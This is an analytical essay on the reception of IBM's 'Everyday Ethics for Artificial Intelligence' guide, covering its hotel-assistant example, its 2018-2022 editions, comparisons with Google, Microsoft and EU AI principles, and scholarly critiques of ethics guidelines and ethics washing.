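# The reception of IBM's "Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence" among the AI principles of 2018 and 2019

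## The IBM guide and the principles published around it

*Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* is a short ethics guide for people who design and build AI systems. Three IBM designers, Adam Cutler, Milena Pribić and Lawrence Humphrey, wrote it, and scholars usually cite it as "Cutler et al." IBM released it in September 2018, when companies, public bodies and associations were issuing dozens of principles documents, which are legally non-binding statements of how people ought to develop or use AI. The IBM text is a practitioner guide that gives product teams actions to take and questions to discuss in their daily work.

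Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. They connect the surge with public fears that AI would take jobs, help malicious actors, escape accountability and spread bias. Governments responded by appointing expert committees, and companies that depended on AI wrote their own principles. Jobin and colleagues also say that issuers wanted an AI ethics that suited their priorities, and that critics suspected companies of using nonbinding rules to avoid binding regulation.

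Technology companies were under pressure from governments and employees in the spring of 2018. Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented the company's principles at a Paris technology conference on 24 May, just after the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had called on technology companies to accept their social responsibilities, according to VentureBeat's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty calls on developers to embrace responsible AI principles* (2018). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, began to apply the next day. Thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google published its own principles two weeks after Rometty's speech.

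### Where the guide came from

The guide grew out of Pribić's work designing the personality of an AI tutor. Pribić noticed that small changes in tone altered how students treated it, and some began to refer to it as a real person. In an interview for All Tech Is Human's *CHANGEMAKERS* during the COVID-19 pandemic, Pribić recalled wanting a resource that anyone on a team could use in such a situation.

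The designers drew the guide's substance from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a much longer document from the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. Pribić told All Tech Is Human that they wanted "a digestible version of that in our own voice". With Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, they chose the five areas they thought most pressing: accountability, value alignment, explainability, fairness and user data rights.

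The debt is easy to trace in the first edition, which survives in a Korean translation. In *인공지능을 위한 일상의 윤리*, Cutler, Pribić and Humphrey (2018) thank Rossi first among five people, and five of their 23 references lead to IEEE pages. Two of the quotations set beside the text also come from the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. In one of them, the question "But whose norms?" follows the observation that people will expect machines in human communities to follow those communities' norms.

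The IEEE later borrowed from the guide in turn. An overview of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2023) reprints two sentences from the guide in its pages of praise, and an IEEE companion text for business repeats almost word for word the guide's advice that designers and developers should never work in a vacuum. The reprinted sentences are weak evidence of the guide's standing, since they compliment the IEEE.

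### How an area works: the hotel assistant

Each area opens with a one-sentence rule and a paragraph of reasons, followed by recommended actions, points to consider, questions for the team and an example. All the areas use the same example. In the web version, IBM's *Everyday ethics for AI*, a hotel chain wants an in-room voice assistant to introduce guests to the room and its services in their preferred language, control the room's facilities and pass requests to staff.

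The rule for explainability is that people should be able to perceive, detect and understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. IBM's *Explainability*, the English text of that area, has four actions under it:

- let users ask at any time why the system is doing what it is doing, and make this clear in the interface;
- make decision processes open to review, above all where the system handles health, biometric or identifying data;
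- where the system helps with a highly sensitive decision, give the user a sufficient explanation of the recommendation, the data and the reasoning;
- keep a record of the system's decision processes and allow others to verify them.

The points to consider partly qualify these actions. For instance, users of a financial investment algorithm may have no access to its full decision process, but they should at least know in general what the system is for. The guide then lists questions for the team to answer. How can the team explain the system without spoiling the user's experience? Does it need to hide some processes for security or intellectual property reasons, and how will it explain this to users?

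In the hotel example, the team first applies the GDPR by requiring guests to opt in before using the assistant. It also adds a display that shows how the assistant makes its suggestions. A researcher then interviews guests and learns that they want to choose whether the system stores their personal information. The team builds consent into the voice and screen controls. When the assistant recommends places to visit, a guest can ask why it chose them and which data it used.

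This is much closer to a design brief than anything in a typical list of principles. A tester could check in a few minutes whether the "why" function exists, but the guide contains no test for whether an explanation is sufficient and leaves the criteria to the industry and the use case. The hotel is also an easy setting. A bad restaurant tip spoils a guest's evening, while someone refused a loan would need much more from the same four actions.

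The other areas follow the same structure. IBM's *Accountability* tells teams to keep detailed records of their design decisions and to understand where the company's responsibility for the software ends. The hotel team lets guests switch the assistant off at any time. IBM's *Value alignment* is about designing for the norms and values of a user group, a narrower meaning than in AI safety research, where the term often concerns the goals of very capable systems. It tells teams to consult design researchers, policymakers and academics to learn about those norms and values. The hotel assistant's microphone has to listen constantly for a wake word, so the team explains this to guests and deletes the audio every five seconds.

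In the fairness example, the team finds bias in guest data inherited from the hotel and retrains its model on a larger and more varied set. Cutler and colleagues add a two-page list of human biases, from anchoring to the sunk cost fallacy, for team members to look for in themselves. User data rights has the most recommended actions, with six. In its example, the hotel's guests can delete their data even after checkout. The first edition has twenty recommended actions and seventeen questions.

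### From areas to practices: the editions of 2018, 2019 and 2022

IBM presented the first edition as the beginning of a conversation and invited readers to use it, break it and send feedback, in a statement of purpose that OECD's *IBM Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces in a catalogue of AI tools. The 2019 edition kept the five areas and the hotel example, but some wording changed between versions. The undated web version tells designers that users should always know they are dealing with an AI, a sentence missing from the Korean text of September 2018.

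The 2022 revision, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Cutler and Pribić, 2022), went further. It no longer lists Humphrey as an author, and its five areas are now five "practices" with verbs in their titles. Accountability became "consider outcomes", value alignment became "align with norms and values", and fairness became minimizing bias and improving inclusivity. The last two practices are to ensure explainability and to protect users' data. The guide still has twenty actions and seventeen questions, most of them lightly edited, and still uses the hotel as its example.

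The 2022 edition adds a link to the rest of IBM's work. It presents the practices alongside the company's five "pillars" of trustworthy AI (explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy). It also lists five sets of software tools, which are for explaining a model's output, testing the model for bias, defending it against attack, documenting it in a kind of nutrition label and assessing its privacy risks. Cutler and Pribić close by admitting that "good intentions and general statements aren't enough" and that IBM must tie its pillars to its practices.

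The toolkits are tied to the guide fairly loosely. Each matches one pillar, but considering outcomes and aligning with norms and values, the two practices that depend most on human judgement, have neither a pillar nor a toolkit. The actions also don't specify when a team should run each tool. IBM did, however, launch the toolkit for bias, AI Fairness 360, in the same month as the guide. MC Press Online carried the announcement in *IBM Takes Major Step in Breaking Open the Black Box of AI*. According to IBM's *2018 Corporate Responsibility Report*, the toolkit held more than 70 measures of fairness and ten algorithms for reducing bias. The first edition of the guide does not mention AI Fairness 360, but it does point to a proposal from IBM's researchers for the nutrition-label idea.

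The quotations also changed, and are arguably weaker in the later edition. In 2018 the explainability area quoted a line from IBM's data policy: if companies cannot explain what went into an algorithm's recommendations, their systems should not be on the market. This was the closest the guide came to a sanction. The 2022 edition replaced it with a milder line, that systems with significant implications for individuals should be able to explain their conclusions. It also replaced the IEEE's question about whose norms a machine should follow with a passage on IBM as the partner that businesses need. Links to IBM's own sites rose from five of 23 references to eleven of 18, while links to the IEEE fell from five to one.

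### IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency

IBM already had its Principles for Trust and Transparency when the guide came out. They have three headings: AI exists to augment human intelligence, data and the insights drawn from it belong to whoever created them, and new technology must be transparent and explainable. Under these, the company promises to make clear when and why it applies AI, where the training data mainly came from and what methods it used. It concedes that nobody can fully eliminate bias and promises to keep testing for it.

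Much of the text concerns IBM's business clients and has little to do with AI. IBM says that it will not use client data without the client's agreement and that it does not put "backdoors" in its products for government agencies. It also takes political positions, opposing taxes on automation and laws that force companies to store data within a country's borders. The text says little about people like the hotel guest in the guide's example. It treats client data as belonging to the client, which in that example would be the hotel chain, whereas in the guide the hotel tells guests that it does not own their data.

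The guide and the Principles had little connection at first. The 2018 guide lists 23 references, but the Principles, then four months old, are not among them. For teams looking for values to start from, the guide instead recommends IBM's standards of corporate responsibility. Cutler and Pribić added the Principles to that advice in 2022.

One review of the field dates the Principles to 17 January 2018, but IBM's report for 2018 has the company establishing them in May 2018. *Trust and Responsibility. Earned and Practiced Daily* (Miranda, 2019), a statement for IBM, also gives May as the month of publication, and Rometty's Paris speech on 24 May is consistent with both. The January date probably belongs to an older text, with the year off by one. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Rometty had issued three "Principles for the Cognitive Era" on 17 January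 2017. Fortune (2017) lists them as purpose, transparency and skills.

The two sets are easy to confuse because IBM reused its own sentences. The Principles for Trust and Transparency, which date from May 2018, took their promises about when AI is in use, sources of data and clients' ownership of their business models almost unchanged from the older statement, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*. They added the heading on data ownership and the demand that AI be explainable, and moved skills under the first heading. More than a year after the change, *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) still listed the older principles of purpose, transparency and skills as IBM's.

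### Google, Microsoft and the European Commission's experts

Google's AI Principles, which its chief executive Sundar Pichai published on 7 June 2018, have seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy and meet high scientific standards, and Google should make it available for uses that accord with the rest. Pichai then named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

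- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue, which it dropped in 2025, was the firmest part of any of the company documents, but each item left room for interpretation. Google could still proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The clause on weapons depended on a system's *principal* purpose, and Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

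Microsoft set out six principles in *The Future Computed*, a book published in January 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. The book ruled out no uses of AI, but it named an internal committee on AI ethics, Aether, to advise the company. Microsoft also had a guide for practitioners, a set of ten guidelines for developers of conversational AI, which the hotel team could have used as well as IBM's. Jobin and colleagues list the two guides next to each other in their inventory.

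The EU Guidelines, in full the "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI", came from a High-Level Expert Group that the European Commission had appointed. Rossi was a member, and IBM counts the work among its own activities. The group published the final text in April 2019. Under its seven requirements:

- people keep control of AI systems and can oversee them;
- the systems are secure and work reliably;
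- organisations protect personal data and manage it properly;
- people can trace and understand how a system reaches its results;
- the systems avoid unfair bias and are accessible to everyone;
- AI benefits society and spares the environment;
- someone answers for each system and its results.

An assessment list turns each of these into questions for the organisations that develop or deploy a system. The group asked organisations to pilot the list and revised it in 2020. On explainability, a team has to ask how far people can understand the system's decisions and whether all users can follow the explanation of a particular outcome. The EU Guidelines use a similar method to the IBM guide but also cover the environment and effects on society at large, on which the guide has nothing comparable. The assessment list has no worked example like the guide's.

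The table compares the five documents as first published.

| Document | Who is addressed | What is forbidden | What the reader must do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guide (IBM, September 2018) | Designers and developers, at IBM or elsewhere | Use of another company's data without permission; AI that users cannot perceive | Work through twenty actions and seventeen questions | The team itself | Nothing; IBM disclaims liability for reliance on the text |
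| IBM's Principles (May 2018) | IBM's clients, governments and other technology companies | Backdoors for governments; use of client data without agreement | Nothing specific; the commitments are IBM's | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Google's AI Principles (June 2018) | Google's own staff, and the public | Four kinds of application | Pursue seven objectives | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Microsoft's six principles (January 2018) | Microsoft, and the industry and governments more widely | No category of use | Apply six general principles | Aether, an internal advisory committee | Nothing stated |
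| EU Guidelines (April 2019) | Everyone who develops, deploys, uses or is affected by AI | Nothing outright; the group lists uses that raise critical concerns | Meet seven requirements and answer the assessment list | The organisation itself; auditors in some cases | Nothing under the Guidelines; existing law applies separately |

As the third and fourth columns show, Google excluded whole classes of product but gave engineers almost no instructions. The IBM guide gives many instructions, but a team could follow them and build nearly anything, provided it kept records, asked for consent and explained the result. For example, a designer working on a surveillance product could faithfully follow all twenty actions without finding a reason in them to stop.

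The companies soon added checks that their first texts lacked. Google described an internal review process at the end of 2018. IBM formed an AI Ethics Board in 2019, which IBM (2024) calls a centrepiece of how it governs AI. Such a board can delay a product, which a guide cannot do, but it answers to the company, and including it would barely change the last column of the table.

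## How researchers and institutions cited the guide

Researchers had begun to compare AI principles documents by the end of 2018. Three reviews from 2019 and 2020 include the guide, although it is written for practitioners and most of the documents listed with it state the values of a company or government. Most of the citations described below list the guide without discussing its advice, and a reviewer could discuss the advice without knowing whether any product team had used it.

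### Reviews of AI principles

Jobin and colleagues made the broadest search. They found 27 texts through four web pages that collect links to AI principles. Six Google queries, run while logged out and with the browser's history erased, added 28 more. The references in those texts led to another 17, and the team added 12 later documents up to 23 April 2019. Regardless of its influence or quality, a document qualified if it came from an institution, concerned AI, expressed a moral preference for some course of action and was in one of the five languages the researchers spoke.

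The guide and IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency both appeared in the first thirty results of a Google search. The guide's inclusion among the 84 documents therefore shows that it was easy to find within months of its release.

Jobin and colleagues recorded the guide's audience as "designers", although the subtitle in their own inventory also names developers. Of the 84 documents they reviewed, 27 addressed several groups and 24 addressed the issuer's own staff or members. Only three were specifically for developers or designers outside the issuer: IBM's guide, Microsoft's guidelines for conversational AI, and a code of conduct for health technology from the UK's Department of Health and Social Care. This count somewhat understates how common such documents were, because the reviewers counted texts with mixed audiences separately, including a set of principles for accountable algorithms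 meant for developers and product managers.

The reviewers sorted what they read under eleven ethical principles. The table matches each of the guide's five areas with the closest principle and shows how often the discussion of that principle cites the guide.

| Area of the guide | Nearest principle in the review | Documents counted under it | Citations of the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Responsibility | 60 | None |
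| Value alignment | Beneficence, in part | 41 | None |
| Explainability | Transparency | 73 | Two |
| Fairness | Justice and fairness | 68 | One |
| User data rights | Privacy | 47 | None |

The review cites the guide three times, always with other documents. The guide is one of ten cited for applying transparency to interactions between people and AI, one of twelve for the claim that transparency fosters trust, and one of sixteen for treating justice as fairness.

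Jobin and colleagues may well have counted the guide under accountability and privacy without citing it, so the empty cells do not show that they found nothing in it on those subjects. Their discussion of privacy cites only 31 of the 47 documents they count under it, and their discussion of responsibility cites 28 of 60. Still, it is a little odd that they leave the guide out when they report that some documents hold designers responsible for what AI does, since designers' responsibility is its opening subject. They cite two texts there, one of which is the second version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the project from which the guide drew its substance. The guide is also not among the fifteen documents they cite on unwanted bias, although it has a two-page list of human biases.

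Jobin and colleagues cite an older IBM statement, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* (January 2017), five times, once for the hope that AI will "fulfill its world changing potential". Their inventory lists its successor, the Principles for Trust and Transparency, but the reference list leads to the older statement, which probably explains why the review dates the Principles to a January. Apart from the three group citations of the guide, everything their discussion attributes to IBM comes from this earlier statement, which the company had already replaced.

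Jobin and colleagues point out in their review that collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. The guide's hotel example has this problem, since the team gathers more guest data to make the system fairer but also lets guests delete theirs. The team would have to decide how much data it needed and what to do with a trained model once guests had withdrawn their data. Jobin and colleagues discuss the conflict only in general terms, and they had little reason to do more because they were looking for patterns across 84 texts.

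Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared a smaller set of 22 documents and argued that such guidelines seldom affect what developers do. He searched Google and five academic databases, took the first 25 results for each query and then checked a public inventory of guidelines for anything he had missed. He left out texts more than five years old, not in English or concerned with a single country, with exceptions for major powers.

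Hagendorff also generally excluded corporate policies, but he made an exception for the "brief principle lists" of Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM, including the guide, because media coverage had made them well known. This is some evidence that the guide, or at least IBM, was visible in 2019. However, he was wrong to describe the guide as a brief principle list.

Hagendorff's table wrongly describes the guide as IBM's "short list of keywords" for the ethical use of AI, even though it gives the guide's length as 4,488 words. That is more than twice the combined length of Google's principles (882 words), OpenAI's charter (441), DeepMind's principles (417) and Microsoft's (75). It is also close to the 4,754 words of the Université de Montréal's Montréal Declaration, which Hagendorff calls a code of ethics. "Keywords" would fairly describe the guide's five headings, or the three headings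 of IBM's Principles, but he cites the guide itself, by Cutler and colleagues, and counted the words of the full working document.

The table then lists six ethical aspects for the guide, meaning that Hagendorff judged it to cover six of 22 issues. The issues include privacy, accountability, safety, the future of employment, the protection of whistleblowers and the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and poorly visible human labour. Hagendorff normally counted an issue only if a document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph. If a document was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions, a mention was enough.

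Because of that allowance, very different texts can get the same score. Microsoft's 75 words also earned six marks, as did the principles of Google and DeepMind. Microsoft could get a mark for a phrase, while IBM presumably needed a paragraph. A second paragraph on the same issue, a recommended action, a question for the team or a worked example added nothing to the score. IBM's guide would probably have scored the same with only one explanatory paragraph per issue, without its twenty actions and hotel example.

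The count is reasonable for its purpose of finding which subjects the field discusses and which it neglects. It shows that the guide is narrow, since industry documents covered 9.1 aspects on average and scientific ones 10.8. But the industry average is a somewhat misleading comparison for a company's text, because Hagendorff classes the two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* as industry documents, and they scored 14 and 18. Without them the average falls to 6.8, which makes the guide look fairly ordinary.

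Hagendorff also notes from the table that accountability, privacy and fairness appear in about 80% of the documents, and that engineers have or can develop technical fixes for them. He connects this with a way of thinking that treats AI systems as isolated objects for experts to optimise and neglects care, welfare and the social relations around a system. The guide partly fits this description. Three of its five areas are on his list of popular subjects, and its example is mostly confined to the hotel. But its actions are mostly about people. The team interviews guests, consults outsiders and examines its own biases. Hagendorff's table lists "none" for the guide under notes on technical implementation.

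In his account of the available tools, Hagendorff also makes the small mistake of attributing IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. A reader of the article would think IBM had published a list of keywords and no fairness toolkit, when it had released a working guide and a toolkit in the same month.

Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) also use the guide to represent IBM in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of 36 documents completed in January 2020. They use an edition they date to October 2019 and leave out the Principles for Trust and Transparency. Two of the three reviews therefore use only the guide to represent IBM, though in different editions.

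Using the guide rather than IBM's Principles to represent the company affects what these reviews' comparisons can show. Google's principles are commitments about its own conduct, and their natural counterpart is IBM's Principles, which also consist largely of promises. The guide commits IBM to almost nothing. Readers who use these reviews to compare the two companies are comparing Google's promises with IBM's advice to designers, and could easily mistake the advice for a promise. IBM may also have received fewer marks in Hagendorff's table as a result, because the Principles deal with workers' skills and taxes on automation, employment policy issues that have little place in a product design guide.

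### IEEE's advice to businesses

The IEEE, whose work had inspired the guide, treated it somewhat more fully. *Ethically Aligned Design for Business* is a short IEEE paper for companies that are starting to use AI. It is undated, but the latest sources it cites are from July 2019. It repeats the advice about never working in a vacuum and quotes three sentences from the guide's accountability area, with the guide's title and a footnote. In the first, Cutler and colleagues hold "every person involved in the creation of AI at any step" accountable for considering the system's effects on the world. In the other two, they explain that people write the algorithms, define success and decide how to use the system.

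IEEE's committee uses this quotation to persuade managers that ethics is not a job for a few specialists, then turns to the skills a company should hire or teach. The quoted passage is about responsibility, a topic on which Jobin and colleagues did not cite the guide.

The citation is not independent, because an author of the guide helped to lead the group that quoted it. Cutler is listed as co-chair of the committee that wrote the paper, and Pribić is among the members quoted in it. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit around the time of IBM's Think 2021 conference, Pribić, posting as mpribic, also described herself as a co-chair. The other members came from companies including Google, Intel, Salesforce, Vodafone, LEGO and BP, and they evidently accepted the passage in a paper that carried their names. According to a note in the paper, members' quoted opinions are their own, so the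 passage does not show what their employers thought.

The paper also shows what the guide's advice looks like when someone develops it for a whole company. The guide tells teams to keep detailed records of their design decisions. IEEE lists what those records should contain, including:

- the product's goals, audience and intended uses;
- uses for which nobody should employ the product;
- past and present team members, and the key decisions they made;
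- standard descriptions of the models and datasets;
- intended and unintended consequences, with plans to reduce harm;
- customer feedback and known incidents.

It adds a scale on which companies can rate themselves as lagging, basic, advanced or leading. The scale covers training, leadership support, measurement and effects on the organisation. In a lagging company, employees have to find resources on AI ethics themselves. A leading company has worked ethics into every role, rewards ethical behaviour and attaches consequences to unethical behaviour.

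A team at a lagging company could use the IBM guide, but nobody would have to give the team time to do so or act on its findings. IEEE's committee treats providing that time and acting on the findings as part of the task, whereas the guide mostly assumes both will happen. Calling the paper an application of the guide would overstate the connection, since neither its scale nor its list of records refers to the guide. Some influence is likely, because the two documents share some authors.

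### Signs of use

There is much less evidence that teams used the guide. The OECD lists it in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and invites users to describe their experience with it, but the entry has no use cases. It also carries a disclaimer that neither the OECD nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the tools.

An empty form is weak evidence that the guide went unused, because teams seldom tell a public catalogue which documents they discussed in a meeting. A designer could read the guide, change a consent screen and never mention it to anyone. The listing does show that the catalogue's compilers considered the guide a tool, which is a better classification than Hagendorff's.

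In the Reddit session, Pribić wrote that everything since 2018 had been about building on the guide, and that the work now involved IBM's AI Ethics Board. But when asked for an example of a recent exercise with a client, Pribić named other materials. These included Team Essentials for AI, a series of exercises that help a team agree on a project's aims and scope, and Layers of Effect, in which participants think through the indirect consequences of what they are creating. Pribić recommended IBM's toolkits for documentation, fairness and explanation to someone who asked about technical approaches.

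By 2021 the guide seems to have been a source for IBM's client workshops more than a text that people worked through in them. That would fit the designers' original wish to start a conversation and revise the guide as they went. Layers of Effect also addresses a product's wider social effects, which the hotel example largely omits. Pribić illustrated it with Facebook, which began as "just" a social media platform and came to heavily influence politics around the world. A team could answer the guide's questions about consent and explanation well and still miss such an effect.

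The account comes from Pribić, one of the guide's authors, who was answering questions in public as IBM's design representative for AI ethics. Pribić said the sessions had helped clients see the benefit of discussing ethics at the start of a project, but described no product that a client had changed as a result. None of the works discussed here is mainly about the guide, and none reports a trial comparing a team that used it with one that did not.

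## Whether principles and practitioner guides can guide conduct

Without such a trial, the dispute over guides and principles has mostly been about how designers, companies and professions behave.

### Ethics as a daily practice

Pribić made the most direct case for the guide in the interview with All Tech Is Human. In Pribić's view, teams rarely overlook one of the five areas entirely but more often treat it superficially, so reading the guide once or chatting about it casually achieves little. Pribić argues that designers have to apply its questions to their decisions until asking them becomes "like muscle memory". Pribić calls this "behavior change for practitioners" and describes the guide as a first step towards it. The guide is meant for group discussion and includes specific tasks, without feeling like a checklist.

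Pribić also argues that a product's designers know its users best and "don't need permission" to start designing in a way that builds trust. This argument has merit because no ethics board will ever see the hundreds of small choices a product team makes, such as the default setting on a consent screen or the sentence that tells a hotel guest the microphone is on. The team's habits may be the only influence on those choices.

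Although Hagendorff doubts guidelines, he proposes something similar. He thinks fixed rules encourage people to tick boxes, and he wants AI ethics to draw more on virtue ethics, which concerns a person's character and habits. Developers would learn to notice the consequences of their work and find the courage to refuse some of it. But he also wants new laws, independent audits and complaints bodies that compensate people for harm. Pribić calls governance and standards crucial in a large company, but the argument for the guide depends mainly on persuading individuals. A designer can reword a consent screen without asking anyone, but good habits don't give them the authority to delay a launch.

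### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, AI principles documents had converged on ideas that closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance is misleading because AI development lacks four things that support these principles in medicine.

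One is a common aim, backed by duties to the people served. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and professional codes and regulation require doctors to promote the patient's interests. AI developers, their employers and the people affected may want different things, and a company's main duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt grants that hospitals and drug companies also need money, but says strict regulation limits what they may do to get it. A practitioner guide can't create a duty of this kind. IBM's guide favors the hotel guest on questions of data, but the hotel is the paying client, and little besides data protection law would oblige the team to resist it.

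Medicine also has a long professional history in which failures led to new norms. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of the late 1970s followed abuses in American research such as the Tuskegee study. Software engineers have codes of ethics from the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, which Mittelstadt considers short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms. A guide can help by describing in some detail what a conscientious team does. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was also narrow, and later versions covered more of what doctors owe patients. A defender could see IBM's editions as a similar beginning, although IBM's designers revised their guide when they chose to, while scandals and new laws drove many of the revisions in medicine.

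The third support is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Mittelstadt argues that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people can disagree about what they require. Two colleagues may agree that the hotel assistant should be fair, yet one may want it to understand every guest equally well while the other wants it to work as well as possible for most guests. Their agreement on the principle does not justify either requirement, so each step from principle to norm to specification needs its own justification. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and professional boards to help justify these steps.

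The guide is an attempt at such a method, and its actions and hotel example give a team much more guidance than the word "fairness" would. The method has not been shown to work. Mittelstadt says that earlier approaches to ethical design bring values and stakeholders into the process but struggle to establish how far the finished product reflects them. The guide has the same problem, since its introduction leaves the criteria and metrics to "individuals and groups".

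Finally, doctors are held accountable through malpractice law, licences and boards that can end a career, whereas developers expelled from a professional association can keep working. Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. A guide could at most help prepare for such oversight, because an outside auditor could inspect the design records it recommends.

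A practitioner guide could therefore supply some of the norms and part of a method, but neither the duties nor the sanctions, which seriously limits what anyone should expect of it. It could still improve many consent screens, even in a profession that had none of medicine's four supports. This is consistent with Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles alone cannot *guarantee* ethical AI, and Pribić never promised a guarantee.

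### Ethics in place of law

Some critics think guidelines do harm even where their advice is sound. Hagendorff argues that companies use them to suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself, which discourages binding law. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members include IBM, Google and Facebook. A company can point to its membership to quieten calls for serious regulation.

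Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, makes a similar charge against governments as well as companies. He connects it with ethics washing, the use of ethical talk to look responsible or forestall regulation without changing conduct. DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes his example of a 2018 panel, where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

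That example is persuasive because it compares the talk with a specific breach. The charge is harder to make against the IBM guide, which tells product teams to comply with the GDPR and find out which other laws apply to their system. IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency look much more like a contribution to lobbying, because they object to particular taxes and data laws. Still, a legislator might take the existence of both documents as a sign that IBM needed little supervision.

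The prediction about law has a mixed record. Years of voluntary guidelines did not prevent the European Union from passing its AI Act, though they may have delayed or softened it. IBM's *What is AI ethics?*, an explainer updated in April 2026, mentions the Act and describes many existing guidelines as voluntary frameworks from scientists and industry groups.

Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, found considerable variation in how firms use ethics, which counts against a single verdict on all of them. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but warns that condemning it has led people to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy. The warning seems right given the critics' own aims, because someone who treats every appeal to ethics as public relations will find it hard to explain what is wrong with a lawful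 but harmful product.

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) focused more on the terms of the debate. They analysed prominent statements of values for AI and concluded that these adopt some of the critics' language but fit it into a "limited, technologically deterministic, expert-driven view" of ethics. Mittelstadt draws on their work to argue that AI ethics treats harm as the result of poor design and largely fails to question the business behind the product.

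This criticism only partly applies to the guide. Its introduction describes ethical decision-making as not "just another form of technical problem solving", and most of the guide's actions concern people. But its example begins after the hotel chain has decided to put a voice assistant in its bedrooms. The team considers how to make the microphone acceptable, but not whether a light switch and a telephone would serve guests just as well.

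### Whether designers carry too much of the blame

Mittelstadt also objects that many AI ethics documents resemble codes for individual professionals. They focus on unethical people rather than unethical organisations, although employers constrain what their developers can do. Staff who put the public interest before the company's may face serious personal consequences.

The guide's section on accountability gives this objection considerable support. The section makes "AI designers and developers" responsible for considering a system's design, decisions and outcomes. Beside the text, IBM prints a journalist's summary of a 2018 survey in which nearly half the developers thought the people creating AI should be responsible for considering its ramifications. The journalist writes, "Not the bosses. Not the middle managers. The coders." The survey measured developers' opinions, so it can't show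 that coders have the power to act on what they consider.

Other lines in the same area place some responsibility outside the team. The sentence that holds every person involved accountable ends with "as are the companies invested in its development". According to one action, a team may have no control over how a client uses its tool. Another calls for clear company policies from the first day, which is a job for management, but ends by telling designers that "it is your responsibility to know". The guide thus treats companies as accountable but assigns nearly all the work to the team.

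In 2022, Cutler and Pribić dropped the quotation about coders. Under their revised rule, people should take accountability for outcomes "no matter your role". This wording usefully includes managers, but it does not distinguish a vice-president's responsibility from a junior designer's.

There is still a reasonable argument for addressing individuals. In a large project everyone can assume that ethics is somebody else's job, and Hagendorff thinks this diffusion of responsibility will persist unless each person accepts some responsibility. This becomes a problem when people have more responsibility than authority. IBM addresses it outside the guide, through its ethics board and training. According to Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI*, IBM was training all its employees in a method called "ethics by design" and had required every business unit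 to adopt it. That requirement puts a designer in a much stronger position in a disagreement with a product manager than the guide alone would.

### From "what" to "how"

In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) accept that principles give developers little help with their daily work, but still see value in them because agreement on *what* ethical AI should be gives people a shared, if fragile, standard. They say the next task is to work out *how* to meet it. Otherwise companies can go "ethics shopping", choosing whichever principles justify what they already do. They cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions.

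"From What to How" reviewed 425 sources to find existing tools and sorted them into a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. The tools clustered around explaining a model's output during testing. Few helped developers assess the effects on individuals, even fewer helped them assess the effects on society, and most were hard to use.

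Many explanation tools were available, but a true explanation can still mislead. Morley and colleagues describe a mortgage lender that rejects an applicant because of gender but explains, truthfully, that a higher income would have changed the result. The "why" function in IBM's hotel example could mislead in the same way if the assistant told a guest that it chose a restaurant for its seafood but left out that the restaurant pays the hotel for referrals.

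Morley and colleagues list the IBM guide among the documents that set out what ethical AI requires, although it is largely an attempt to explain how to achieve it. They also call for worked examples that follow a principle through each stage of development. The guide's hotel example partly does this, but it names no tools and includes only problems that have solutions.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) treats principles as a "North Star" for internal audits. It proposes that companies check a product against their declared principles before release and analyse the risk of failing to meet them, though the people doing the checking still work for the company. Ryan and Stahl's *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021) addresses the vagueness of principles by compiling the detailed duties that 91 sets of guidelines place on organisations. It does not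 check whether those duties are consistent, and more detail tends to reveal more conflicts.

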